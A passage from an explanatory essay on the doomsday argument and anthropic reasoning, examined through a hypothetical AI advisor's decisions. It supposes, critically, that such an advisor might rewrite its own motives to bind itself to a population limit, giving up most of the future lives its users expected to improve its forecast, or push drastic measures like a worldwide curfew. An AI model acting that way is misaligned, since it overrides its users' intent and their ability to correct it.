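The causal advisor may avoid the problem if the 5% and 30% are objective chances. So far we have treated them as measures of ignorance about facts that are already settled, such as whether some submarine commander would fire if the plan went ahead. Suppose instead that the gamble's outcome depends on a random physical process whose chances everyone knows. A causal decision theorist might then weigh each outcome by its chance instead of by the advisor's belief about what would happen. The comparison would always be 95% against 70%, so the advisor would not change its mind.

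*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) describes a case in which the confidence an observer should have in an outcome under SSA differs from the outcome's chance. Joe is the only observer so far. He builds a quantum device that has a one in ten chance of producing a zero, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him if it produces anything else. Under SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% confident of a zero, because otherwise he would be the first of 10,001 observers.

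This seems to violate the principle that if you know the chance of an event, you should believe in it to that degree. Bostrom replies that the principle doesn't apply when you have certain kinds of extra information, such as Joe's knowledge of his own place among observers. Joe can accept that the chance of a zero is 10% and still expect a zero. An advisor could likewise accept that the gamble has a 70% chance of success and still expect it to fail. What it should then do depends on whether its decision theory uses the chance or the advisor's own degree of belief.

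Others think chance weakens the doomsday argument itself. Leslie held that the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant parts of the future are as good as determined, which Bostrom disputes. *Doomsday and objective chance* claims to defuse the argument with a principle that also applies to other cases where people reason from chances to their own place in the world.

Olum tried to design an experiment that would justify SSA's predictions in such cases, and his attempt helps explain Leslie's view. An experimenter puts people in rooms 1 to 10, and one of them calls a coin toss. If the call is wrong, the experimenter fills the rooms up to number 1,000. To make you a random draw from everyone who ends up in a room, she must decide before the toss whether to put you in the first ten. She can get this right only if she already knows how the coin will land, which nobody can know if the coin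 is truly random.

Real dangers probably involve both ignorance and chance. The submarine commander may already be disposed to fire or not, without the advisor knowing which, and his radar may fail at random. A causal advisor that used chances would avoid the instability only for risks that come from chance.

### Survival with a small population

So far, both options have led to the same enormous population if they succeed. The doomsday update lowers the probability of success because so many people would then be born after us. If success meant a much smaller population, the update would lower that probability by less.

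If the gamble's success would lead to only 400 billion people in total, M/m is 2 and the formula gives 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 54%. Even after the advisor updates both probabilities, the gamble again seems far better than carrying on, at 54% against 1.9%.

But the advisor doesn't need the gamble to get this result. It could carry on, avoid the 30% risk, and limit humanity to 400 billion births if it survives. Humanity's chance of getting past the 200 billionth birth would then be about 90%.

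| Action | Chance of a long future on ordinary evidence | Chance after the update | Expected total births after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, 200 trillion if it goes well | 95% | 1.9% | 3.9 trillion |
| Gamble, 200 trillion if it succeeds | 70% | 0.23% | 0.67 trillion |
| Gamble, 400 billion if it succeeds | 70% | 54% | 0.31 trillion |
| Carry on, with a limit of 400 billion | 95% | 90% | 0.38 trillion |

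(In the last two rows, a "long future" means getting past 200 billion births and reaching 400 billion.)

An evidential advisor that cares only about whether humanity avoids an early end would choose the last row, while one that wants as many lives as possible would choose the first. The first row has almost the worst chance of a long future, but its small chance of 200 trillion people gives it about ten times the expected births of the last row, which has a large chance of 400 billion. An evidential advisor told to "make sure humanity survives" could therefore restrict the population severely, even if its users had assumed that survival would mean a large and flourishing future.

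Bostrom's *FAQ* on the doomsday argument includes a mocking version of this proposal, in which we shoot 90% of the population so that society will last ten times as long. He answers that real countermeasures, such as preventing nuclear or germ warfare, improve our odds of survival, and that limiting population growth would too. He adds that if we ignore the ordinary evidence about each danger, as Gott's rule does, we reach the absurd conclusion that nothing we do can improve those odds. This supports updating the doomsday estimate separately for each action, starting from the ordinary evidence about that action.

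Preventing a war removes a danger, but the limit of 400 billion takes effect only after the 200 billionth birth, by which time humanity has already avoided the early end in H1. The limit therefore can't prevent a war in the next few centuries, yet adopting it raises the advisor's estimate of the chance of avoiding one from 1.9% to 90%.

### Adam, Eve and the serpent

Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases have this feature in a purer form. In the lazy hunter's scheme, Adam intends to have children unless a wounded deer comes by, so he becomes confident that one will. Bostrom tells two other stories about the couple, and the simplest involves a serpent.

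Adam and Eve know that if Eve becomes pregnant, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. The serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve has a child, they will have been among the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, whereas if she doesn't, they are certain to have been among the first two. Suppose the ordinary chance of pregnancy is a half and a pregnancy would lead to at least two billion people. By SSA, Eve should think her chance of conceiving is less than one in a billion. Medical evidence about conception would make little difference unless it came close to certainty.

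In the other story, Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards. Eve wants the top card to be the queen of spades, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless it is. By SSA, they can then be almost certain of finding the queen on top, as if Eve had gone back in time and arranged the pack.

The serpent's advice resembles the reasoning in the gamble. In both, an ordinary process has a known chance of leading to a huge population, and SSA makes that result seem nearly impossible. The deer and card stories are closer to the population limit, because the people in them adopt a policy about future births and become confident about something the policy can't influence.

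### Bostrom's diagnosis

Bostrom defends his view that Adam's intention is only a sign of the deer, not a cause, by asking what would have happened if Adam had tried his scheme. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, we answer such questions by finding the possible world in which Adam does try it that is most like our own in its laws of nature and its history up to that moment. In that world the deer are standing where they actually stood, and under its laws human intentions can't move them, so no deer would have come.

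Adam can't use this argument to stop expecting a deer, because it relies on our knowledge that many people were born after him. That could not have happened if a deer had appeared and he had remained childless. From Adam's point of view, we are hypothetical people who might know better than he does, and he has no more reason to adopt our beliefs than those of any other hypothetical person.

The advisor is in Adam's position. If there is a long future, historians in the year 50,000 might conclude that the gamble would have had a 70% chance and that the birth rank misled the advisor. But the advisor doesn't know that those historians will exist, and by its own reasoning they almost certainly won't.

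An opponent of SSA might argue that it implies we already have the power to stop gamma-ray bursts. The opponent would reason that we could in principle found UN++ and have it threaten to create more people after each burst, and that SSA gives us strong reason to think the bursts would then not occur. Since we plainly don't have this power, the opponent concludes that SSA is false.

Bostrom argues that even if we should expect the bursts to fail given that we adopt the plan, it doesn't follow that we have the power to make them fail. The probability of a burst given that we adopt the plan can be very low even though adopting it would not have prevented one. That low probability depends on our birth rank, but whether the plan causes the bursts to fail shouldn't depend on who is considering the question.

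Olum finds this defence strained. In his version, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and we resolve to start a huge programme of space colonies if it does. The same reasoning applies if the star has already either exploded or survived but the light hasn't reached us yet, so our plans would seem to change the probability of a past event. He thinks it would be simpler to reject the kind of argument that leads to such conclusions, including the doomsday argument.

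Bostrom's position is consistent, and Olum hasn't shown otherwise. But consistency is a weak defence of a rule that makes people expect things that would almost certainly not happen if they acted on it. Bostrom calls these results deeply counterintuitive, and in his book he uses them as a reason to look for a more general theory that allows narrower reference classes.

He also offers SSA's supporters a reply to the complaint that the rule misleads people. He imagines a hundred prisoners in cells, ninety of them painted blue on the outside and ten red. If every prisoner bets that his own cell is blue, ninety win. The reply is that the ten who lose were unlucky, so the rule isn't to blame, and that Adam and Eve were even more unusual than those ten. He makes the same point in the *FAQ* about Cro-Magnon people, whom the doomsday argument would have misled.

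This reply works less well for an advisor's decisions. If H2 is true, the first 200 billion people make up only 0.1% of humanity, so a rule could mislead all of them and still be right for the other 99.9%. But that 0.1% includes everyone who could prevent the rest from existing. The ten unlucky prisoners lose their own bets, whereas if the rule misled an early generation into a fatal gamble, the large majority whose correct guesses were supposed to justify it would never exist.

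### When the advisor can keep its promises

The UN++ scheme needs a government whose decisions are certain to be carried out, perhaps for many centuries. Human governments can't guarantee this. If a parliament promised today to build a thousand times as many space colonies after a disaster, everyone would know that it had little control over whether its successors kept the promise.

The threat to multiply the total population by a thousand cut the chance of a single burst from 90% to less than 1% only because the government was certain to carry it out. If the government is 99% sure to do so, the chance is 9%, and if it is 90% sure, the chance is 48%. The threat loses its effect quickly as certainty falls, because the burst might then happen without producing the extra people.

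A promise to keep the population small needs much less credibility. If the advisor thinks there is a 10% chance that a surviving humanity will stay within 400 billion births, the chance of avoiding an early end rises from 1.9% to 49%. Even a 1% chance raises it to 10%. If humanity survives, SSA makes it very likely that the limit holds.

This also shows a weakness in the standard example, which allows only two totals. Users who already thought a surviving humanity had a 10% chance of staying this small would have started with a doomsday estimate of about 51% rather than 98%. They would have had much less reason for desperation, even without adopting a new policy.

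An AI advisor could commit itself more firmly than a human government because it might be able to alter itself. Armstrong lists ways an agent can commit to a later decision, such as leaving money with a third party or making a public pledge, and notes that an agent with access to its own motives or decision procedure could rewire them directly. An advisor that did this and controlled enough resources might come close to the stability that UN++ requires. It could then make a binding resolution about the size of the population in ten thousand years and rationally expect to keep it.

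Bostrom thinks that anyone who accepts SSA should consider it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be able to carry out the full UN++ scheme. If we were, either a long series of bursts would fail to happen or we would be among the very first of an astronomically large number of people, and both are extremely improbable under SSA. He also doubts that anyone could be sure enough of the conditions, for instance that the government would never abandon its plan and that there were no aliens in some remote part of the universe. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has suggested that this uncertainty makes these cases somewhat less troubling. Bostrom suspects that it would only make the strangeness smaller and harder to notice.

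The population limit avoids most of these difficulties because it works even at low confidence and doesn't depend on an unlikely series of events. It requires only that the advisor accept SSA, follow evidential decision theory and care more about survival than about the number of lives.

A causal advisor would usually refuse to make resolutions of this kind, but Bostrom mentions an exception. Someone might hold a theory of causation on which a long enough run of coincidences between the government's list and the missing bursts would count as causation. If UN++ expected to adopt the plan, it would then have reason to think the plan worked, and so to adopt it. If it expected not to, it would have reason to think the plan useless, so it should do whatever it first guesses it will do. The causal advisor facing the gamble has the opposite problem, since expecting to choose either option gives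 it a reason to choose the other.

An evidential advisor has no such difficulty and might well adopt the limit. It would then be using its power to rewrite its own motives to bind itself to a promise that does nothing about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or any other danger. The users estimated a 95% chance that 200 trillion people would live. If they were right, the advisor would have given up 99.8% of those lives to improve its own forecast.

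## The view that accepting the argument leads to inaction

An advisor that rejects the gamble might also reject everything else its users propose. Suppose they ask whether to pay for a worldwide network of laboratories to detect dangerous new diseases early, which on ordinary evidence would cut the chance of an early end to humanity from 5% to 4%. The advisor might say no because it thinks an early end is nearly certain, because it gives too little weight to the distant future, or because it doubts that anyone alive can affect the long run.

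### If the end is nearly certain

In the ancient idle argument, a sick man reasons about whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls one, and if he is fated to die of the illness, he will die either way. One or the other must be fated, so he has no reason to call a doctor. Cicero records the argument in *On Fate*, along with a reply by the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus.

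Chrysippus thought that fate settles everything, but he denied that this makes action useless. A sick man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. Similarly, if Laius was fated to be the father of Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he would have had a son whether or not he slept with a woman.

The advisor could use the idle argument against funding the laboratories. Either H1 or H2 is true. If H1 is true, the laboratories will have failed to prevent an early end, and if H2 is true, humanity will have survived without needing them, so the money is wasted either way. The same reasoning would show that nobody should wear a seat belt. It also doesn't depend on the 98% figure, since it would work equally well at 5%.

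The mistake is to assume that humanity didn't need the laboratories if H2 is true. H2 might be true only because one of them detected a disease in time. Choosing an option because it does better under both hypotheses is sound only if the choice doesn't affect which hypothesis is true.

Action can still improve the odds when disaster is likely. If a disease kills 98% of untreated patients and 90% of treated ones, most treated patients will die, but treatment makes them five times as likely to live. The advisor should compare the chance of a long future with and without the laboratories, as Leslie did when he treated his own raised estimate of the risk as a reason for more effort.

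Chrysippus was a determinist, and his reply to fatalism doesn't need an open future. The reply therefore still applies if the future is determined, which is the case where Leslie thinks the doomsday argument works best.

The futurologist Alexey Turchin answers despair differently in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*. He treats researchers' opinions as a kind of prediction market and estimates a probability of about 40% that some form of the doomsday argument is valid. He says attempts to survive are not futile, since the argument may be false. An advisor that gave the standard example a 40% chance of being right, and otherwise kept its users' estimate of 5%, would put the probability of H1 at about 42%. This weighting is a reasonable way to allow for doubt, but Turchin's answer concedes too much to fatalism, because it suggests that effort would be futile if the argument were valid.

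### If the future counts for less

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. Their model uses a discount factor, the weight a person gives to welfare next year relative to the same welfare this year.

Suppose that humanity has a chance M of going extinct each year and that, as long as it survives, each person has a chance m of dying. People who care only about themselves weight next year's welfare by their chance of being alive to enjoy it:

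discount factor for an individual = (1 − M)(1 − m).

They have no reason to care which of the two risks kills them. A family that cares about all its members, present and future, also takes account of births. With a birth rate of b,

discount factor for a dynasty = (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b).

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and the dynasty's factor is just 1 − M. If parents die before they can enjoy their savings, their children will enjoy them instead, but extinction kills the children as well.

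Growiec and Prettner point out that the rates in these formulas are the ones people believe. The doomsday argument could therefore make people less patient even if the world had become no more dangerous.

For a numerical case, we can again turn the advisor's 98% into a constant risk of about 0.6% a year. The users' 5%, spread over the same 630 years, comes to about 0.008% a year. Suppose also that each person has a 1% chance of dying each year and that the population is constant. One unit of welfare a hundred years from now then has these values today:

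| Believed risk of extinction | Value to an individual | Value to a dynasty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008% a year (the users) | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 0.6% a year (the advisor) | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Now consider a sea wall that costs 100 units of welfare today and prevents a loss of 150 units in a hundred years. A dynasty with the users' beliefs values that benefit at 149 and builds the wall. With the advisor's beliefs, it values the benefit at only 80 and leaves the wall unbuilt. (These figures apply the two formulas to the standard example and do not come from the paper.)

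Growiec and Prettner extend this conclusion to spending on preventing extinction. As people see more danger, they focus more on the present, so they invest less in prevention, which makes the danger worse. They allow one exception, for a measure that people believe will work. People could approve such a measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

That exception covers most of the prevention anyone would propose. People fund disease laboratories, for example, because they expect them to reduce the risk. The paper's argument about the effect on prevention is in its discussion, and its model does not include prevention. If we add prevention to the model, the result depends on when the measure takes effect.

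If welfare is the same every year and the yearly extinction risk is M, the expected value of the future, counting from this year, is 1/M years of welfare. Removing all the risk for one year avoids a chance M of losing that future, so it is worth M × 1/M, or one year of welfare. This is true whether the yearly risk is 0.008% or 0.6%. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument therefore has as much reason as before to eliminate a year of extinction risk now.

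But research that would remove one year's extinction risk a century from now is worth 0.99 years of welfare by the users' estimate and only 0.53 by the advisor's. The paradox does arise for prevention that takes a long time to work, and for projects like the sea wall that don't affect extinction risk.

It also depends on treating the 98% as a constant yearly risk, which the doomsday argument doesn't require. In the standard example, another 83 billion people will be born on either hypothesis, so at today's birth rate extinction would not come within the next 630 years. Growiec and Prettner show that a known extinction date does not affect how people discount the years before it. An advisor that took the standard example literally would therefore value the sea wall's benefit at the full 150.

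An advisor without human time preferences would also reject some of the model's other assumptions. It would not discount future welfare on the grounds that the people now giving something up for it will be dead. It also would not share the preferences of what Growiec and Prettner call the "selfish gene", which gives children less weight because each carries only about half of a parent's genes. The advisor would keep the factor 1 − M, because welfare in a hundred years depends on somebody being alive to have it. But it would routinely work out M separately for each policy, which Growiec and Prettner treat as an exception.

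The advisor might become much more impatient if it learnt its time preferences by watching people. According to a survey of experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, adults discount the future by about 33% a year on average, while economists usually use about 5% in models of the whole economy. At 5% a year, the sea wall's benefit would be worth only about 1 unit today, so an advisor that copied this rate would neglect the distant future far more than one that merely accepted the doomsday argument.

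An advisor's moral views could also make it act impatiently even if its estimate of the danger stayed the same. In *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong compares using a resource now with leaving it to the next generation, for whom it will be worth r times as much. Let p be the chance that humanity survives to the next generation, and let q be the factor by which the total number of people who have ever lived will have grown by then.

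A total utilitarian, who wants to maximise the sum of welfare over all lives, leaves the resource if pr is greater than 1. An average utilitarian, who wants to maximise average welfare per life, leaves it only if pr/q is greater than 1, because the same benefit adds less to the average when more people have lived. At today's birth rate, q is about 1.03 for a generation of 25 years, so the average utilitarian needs a return about 3% higher. Armstrong concludes that this extra discounting comes from the average utilitarian's values and isn't a sign of greater danger.

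### If we cannot affect the long run

In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen bases a second doomsday argument on how important you are compared with everyone else who will ever live. He thinks only a narcissist would expect to rank near the top without strong evidence.

He defines a person's importance by the actions open to them. For each possible consequence of an action, he considers how much better or worse it would make human history than if the person had left events alone. He multiplies the size of each difference by its probability and adds up the results for each action. The person's importance is the highest of these totals. By this definition, someone who could prevent extinction but doesn't try is still very important.

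Mogensen then assumes, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and Leslie, that humanity has only recently become able to destroy itself, and that if it survives the next few centuries, it may spread through space and be safe for a very long time. People in the past couldn't reliably predict how their actions would affect our survival, and less will depend on people who live after this "time of perils". So if humanity has a long future, people alive now are among the most important who will ever live.

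He supposes that 10 billion people live through the time of perils and that nobody else is as important. If humanity dies out during this period, after 100 billion people in total, those 10 billion make up 10% of everyone. If the total is 100 trillion, they make up 0.01%. By SSA, being as important as we are is a thousand times more probable if the end comes early. The probability of an early end rises from 5% to 98%, as in the original argument.

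Mogensen thinks the original argument fails but accepts this one as valid. Before you know your birth rank, you know that you are at a particular place and time, and that exactly one person is there whether humanity's total is small or large. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to be that person if the total is the smaller one. But SIA, which treats your existence as evidence for more observers, favours the larger total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

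Learning your birth rank then adds nothing. If someone is at your place and time whether the total number of people is small or large, you must come before everyone who exists only if the total is large, and no other part of your birth rank matters. Mogensen compares this to learning that a witness said a mugger wore a blue jumper. Being told afterwards that the witness said the mugger either wore a blue jumper or was a green elephant tells you nothing more about the jumper.

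He thinks your importance is new evidence for an early end, because knowing that you are here now doesn't tell you that you are more important than everyone who comes later. SIA can't cancel this evidence too, since it has already cancelled the evidence from your place and time, and using it again would count it twice.

This step looks doubtful on Mogensen's own figures. He says that your place and time already put you among the first 100 billion people. Of these, 10 billion live through the time of perils, whether or not another 99.9 trillion people follow. So once you know that you are in the first 100 billion, you have a 10% chance of being important whether the total is 100 billion or 100 trillion, and learning that you are important is not evidence for either total over the other.

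Mogensen is right that your place and time doesn't entail your importance, as the witness's statement entails the one about the elephant. But it doesn't have to. A fact gives no support to either hypothesis if it is equally probable on both, given what you already know. (This objection is a simple count from Mogensen's figures and does not come from the literature.)

The same count applies to an advisor that uses SSA without SIA. Its users' birth ranks have already raised its estimate to 98%, and their importance should not raise it further. If the advisor wrongly treated the two facts as independent evidence, its estimate would rise to 99.998%.

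Mogensen also considers what we would have to believe to avoid the conclusion. We could believe that the risk of extinction never falls, so our high risk is not unusual. But at a constant risk of 15% a century, humanity would probably be extinct within 450 years and almost certainly within 3,000. We could instead believe that the risk falls for a very long time and rises again when the stars stop shining. Our level of risk might then be about average, but we would still be unusually important, because far fewer lives would depend on the people living then than on us.

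Mogensen leans towards the view that we have much less influence than we think. Our efforts to reduce the risk of extinction may have no effect once they pass through large institutions and complicated networks, leaving us powerless to prevent it. Our importance would then be ordinary, and so unsurprising even if humanity has a long future. Mogensen says he isn't sure whether reducing the risk of extinction should still be a high priority if this is true.

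Long-term work is worthwhile only if humanity can have a long future and we can affect it, and Mogensen's reasoning makes that combination improbable. If the end is near, there will probably be nobody in a thousand years to benefit from a seed bank or a stable constitution. If the future is long but we can't influence it, those people will exist, but we have no reliable way to help them.

Suppose an advisor starts out 99% sure that people today can affect the long run, and gives an early end the usual 5% chance whether or not they can. It then weights each possibility by the share of all humans who would be as important as people today. If people today have influence, that share is, as before, 10% with an early end and 0.01% without one. If they have none, we can take the share to be 100%.

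| Can people today affect the long run? | Total number of humans | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 billion | 4.95% | 32.9% |
| Yes | 100 trillion | 94.05% | 0.6% |
| No | 100 billion | 0.05% | 3.3% |
| No | 100 trillion | 0.95% | 63.1% |

The 99% is only an illustration, and Mogensen gives no such figures. The probability the advisor assigns to people being powerless has risen from 1% to 66%. The probability of an early end is 36%, much lower than the 98% in the simple version, but the probability that humanity has both influence and a long future has fallen from 94% to less than 1%.

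A superintelligent advisor would seem to have much better evidence of its own influence than an ordinary voter, since it might be able to disarm every army in the world. But the more important it appeared to be, the more reason the argument would give it to doubt its power. If it counted itself among humanity's observers and appeared to be the most important of them, the chance of its being that observer would be one in 100 billion even on the smaller total. A one-in-a-million suspicion that it had no lasting influence would then outweigh every other possibility.

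It would be hard to persuade the advisor that it can affect the long run. Users could show it a war it had prevented, but nobody can check today whether preventing that war will matter in 50,000 years. The advisor might also become careless, because it would believe that it couldn't ruin the long run either. This is a good reason to distrust the weighting, which is a bad guide for the most powerful agents because it makes them the most certain that they are powerless.

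### If everyone reasons the same way

In a comment on Armstrong's post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, a reader, probably Turchin, describes what could happen if many civilisations gave up for the same reason.

In one thought experiment, there are a thousand civilisations, and 999 of them will die out early. The remaining one can survive, but only if it devotes enormous resources to prevention. Each discovers the doomsday argument while it is still young and concludes that it is almost certainly doomed. It can then enjoy the time it has left, or ignore the argument and put everything it has into surviving. If they all reason alike and choose enjoyment, the one that could have survived dies out too, and no intelligent life is left. If they all try to survive, 999 fail and one succeeds.

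A civilisation interested only in its own welfare and one that cares about the others can make the same choice, although the commenter thinks the first should choose enjoyment and the second should try to survive. Suppose that trying reduces a civilisation's welfare by c and survival adds V. A civilisation that cares only about itself, and doesn't know which of the thousand it is, expects to gain V/1000 − c by trying. If all of them try, their total gain is V − 1000c. Both are positive whenever V is more than 1000c. A civilisation would give up if it cared only about its present members, because V would then leave out nearly everyone who benefits from survival.

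Armstrong replied that the example illustrates anthropic reasoning well, but not the doomsday argument. The civilisations in the example expect to fail but try anyway, because they hope that others making the same decision will succeed. He says a total utilitarian would act this way. Doom is also nearly certain in the example because 999 in every thousand civilisations die out, which can be worked out without knowing anyone's birth rank.

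Turchin makes a similar point in his own paper without the thousand civilisations. He draws on decision theories under which you should choose as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. If people in every endangered civilisation work on prevention, a larger share of civilisations will survive. He therefore advises them to ignore doubts about their efforts that come only from their special position in time.

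He also considers what to do if something destroys every civilisation that follows the most sensible plan. Some civilisations might then do better by choosing a plan at random, perhaps after tossing a coin to decide whether to take that risk. In the end, he prefers working on dangers that any civilisation would face, because this helps even if the doomsday argument is false.

The example is more worrying with the users' numbers. Suppose each of the thousand civilisations has a 5% risk of an early end as long as it keeps up its ordinary precautions. Each has an advisor that considers only the birth ranks of that civilisation's species, and all thousand advisors conclude that the chance of an early end is 98%. If they all recommend dropping the precautions as pointless, they put at risk about 950 civilisations that would otherwise have had a long future.

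## The views that it calls for more care, or for no change in action

John Leslie would have told those thousand civilisations to keep up their precautions. He thought the doomsday argument should make people more careful, because it only shifts probabilities and people can still lower the risk. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, he also wanted workable plans for dealing with weapons based on nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules).

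Leslie put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70%, as quoted in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, Times Higher Education's review of his 1996 book. Three years later, he held that people who accept even a weakened form of the argument, which allows for an undetermined future, will re-estimate the size of the threats. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) concluded that our chances of colonising the galaxy can't be high, but that we should work to make them as high as possible.

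Leslie already counted AI among the dangers. In his 1996 article, he thought that ordinary computers were a nearer threat than nanotechnology, because they helped to control nuclear weapons and because several AI researchers had suggested that it might be good if computers replaced all of us. An AI advisor that took his advice would have to count systems like itself among the dangers.

### What a precaution is worth after the update

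The disease laboratories discussed earlier would cut the ordinary risk of an early end from 5% to 4%. If the advisor applies the doomsday update to both options, the laboratories raise humanity's chance of a long future from 1.86% to

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.04 × 1,000) = 2.34%.

The users see a gain of one percentage point, while the advisor sees a gain of about half a point. Half a percent of 200 trillion lives is still about a trillion lives, so the advisor has good reason to fund the laboratories. But accepting the doomsday argument has halved the laboratories' value, which is odd if the argument is supposed to be a reason for more care.

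Leslie's conclusion fits better with his own update, which is much milder. With his factor of about 13, the laboratories raise the chance of survival from 60% to a little over 65%, so the update makes them more than five times as valuable.

| Ordinary risk of an early end | Chance of a long future with Leslie's milder update | Chance of a long future with the thousandfold update |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.9% |
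| 4% | 65% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 89% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

(These figures, and others below that have no named source, extend the standard example by simple arithmetic.)

With the thousandfold update, the advisor values a small cut in the ordinary risk more than its users do only when that risk is already below about 3%. So whether the doomsday argument calls for more care depends on one's initial estimate of the risk and the size of the update.

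As with the gamble, a causal advisor's view of the laboratories would depend on whether it expected to build them. Suppose that one of the five percentage points of ordinary risk comes from a disease that the laboratories would catch. If the advisor expects not to build them, the disease would end humanity early, so the birth rank raises its probability from 1% to nearly 20%, and the laboratories look well worth building. If the advisor expects to build them, the same disease would be followed by a long future, so the birth rank lowers its probability to about 0.02%, and the laboratories look almost useless.

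This advisor would have no reason to refuse free laboratories. If they were expensive, it might want them until it decided to build them, and then think the decision was a mistake.

According to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, we should expect any action meant to reduce the risk of extinction to fail, much as Olum's gambler should expect to lose.

One can also doubt Leslie's step from greater danger to greater effort for reasons unrelated to birth ranks. In the simplest model of *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing extinction, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future after this century is then v(1 − r)/r. Taking a fixed amount f off this century's risk is worth fv/r, so the benefit is a hundred times greater if the risk is 0.2% a century than if it is 20%. When the risk is high, humanity will probably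 die out soon even if it survives this century, so there is less future to save.

The effect is larger if later centuries are better than earlier ones. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times if it is 0.2%.

The paper allows an exception for a "time of perils", though it doubts that we live in one. The standard example describes such a time, since humanity will reach 200 trillion births if it gets past the 200 billionth. The paper's objection therefore doesn't apply to the example, and the laboratories lose half their value only because of the update.

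### When precaution becomes drastic

If the users asked the advisor to make humanity's survival likely, it might give much higher priority to eliminating the last 1% of ordinary risk than to making the world reasonably safe. In the table, cutting the ordinary risk from 5% to 1% raises the advisor's estimate of survival by only seven points, while removing the last 1% would raise it by another 91.

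At an ordinary risk of 1%, the users might think they had done enough and want to reopen their borders and laboratories. The advisor would still think that humanity had only a 9% chance of surviving. To raise that chance to 50%, it would have to reduce the ordinary risk to about 0.1%, and to raise it to 95%, to about 0.005%. It might then turn to the extreme safety measures described earlier, each of which would reduce the danger.

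The size of the future can also justify drastic precautions, with or without the doomsday argument. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably nothing but disappoints her mother rather than risk giving her grandfather a deadly disease. Her choice seems sensible, and Russell asks how far such trade-offs can go when the chance of harm is tiny but trillions of lives are at stake.

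Suppose a permanent worldwide curfew reduced the lifetime welfare of everyone now alive by a fifth. With about eight billion people, that equals the loss of 1.6 billion whole lives. Users who gave every future life equal weight would accept the curfew if it lowered the ordinary risk by just 0.0008 percentage points. The advisor, starting from the same 5% risk, would require a reduction of about 0.002 points.

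Both figures are so small that almost any curfew that reduces the danger at all would pass. The advisor is slightly harder to persuade than its users, so this result doesn't come from the doomsday argument. The curfew looks worthwhile because 200 trillion lives outweigh almost anything that can happen to eight billion people. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to question how the calculation weighs tiny probabilities and distant lives, or limit what the advisor may do to people for the sake of later generations.

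### Why the stakes can cancel the update

The same 200 trillion lives help explain why an advisor might accept the doomsday argument and carry on much as before. The update makes the long future a thousand times less likely relative to the short one, but a thousand times as many people would live in it.

After the update, the long future has a probability of 1.86% and contributes about 3.73 trillion lives to the expected total. The short future has a probability of 98.14% and contributes about 0.20 trillion. The long future therefore still accounts for about 95% of the expected total.

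This matches the original 95% because SSA divides the probability of each hypothesis by its number of people, and counting lives multiplies by the same number. If we leave out the 117 billion people already born, the long future's share rises to about 98%.

Reducing Suffering calls this the "Pascalian response", after Pascal's argument that a small chance of an enormous reward can be worth betting on. The essay starts with even odds between a short future and one a thousand times as large, so after the update, working for the distant future has the same expected value as working for the near future.

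The response accepts that the end is probably near. Olum, who defends SIA, instead holds that the update cancels out in the probabilities themselves.

The cancellation is exact only compared with someone who ignores how many people each future holds. Users who counted lives from the start would have thought the long future 19,000 times as important as the short one, because it was 19 times as likely and would hold a thousand times as many people. After the update, it is only 19 times as important. That is still a large lead, but it could disappear if the advisor had other reasons to discount the long run.

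Reducing Suffering gives one such reason. If the future is a thousand times as large, we probably can't improve it a thousand times as much, because the effects of our actions may fade or become unpredictable.

Suppose the advisor can either give one unit of welfare to each of the next 83 billion people, or set up an institution that would give one unit to everyone born after the 200 billionth person, if there are any such people. The institution has a 1% chance of lasting that long. Its expected value is about 1.9 trillion units on the users' probabilities, so they should choose it. But its expected value is only about 37 billion units on the advisor's probabilities, so the advisor should help the next 83 billion people instead. Accepting the doomsday argument therefore does change the right choice in this case.

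Even a small doubt about the doomsday argument can outweigh the argument's effect on the decision. The essay recommends acting as though the future might be extremely important, partly because anthropic reasoning is so uncertain. Suppose the advisor is 90% confident of the update and gives the other 10% to the users' original figures. The chance of a long future is then about 11%, and about 85% of the expected lives come from the possibility that the update is wrong. The institution is worth about 220 billion units and becomes the better choice again.

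Counting expected lives also raises a problem that doesn't arise with only two simple hypotheses. Wilkinson points out in *The unexpected value of the future* that the future's expected value is undefined for some probability distributions over how good it might be. Suppose there is a half chance of 200 billion people in total, a quarter chance of 400 billion, an eighth chance of 800 billion, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 100 billion to the expected number of people, so that number has no limit.

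The doomsday update solves this simple case because it gives large totals so little weight that the expected number is 300 billion. But it doesn't work if the value of each life also has no upper limit.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory leaves out the doomsday update because it assigns no probability to who the agent is. It uses the probabilities an outsider would give, such as the users' 95%, and selects the decision that would best serve the agent's values.

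Armstrong develops the theory from a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they use a drug to make her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is.

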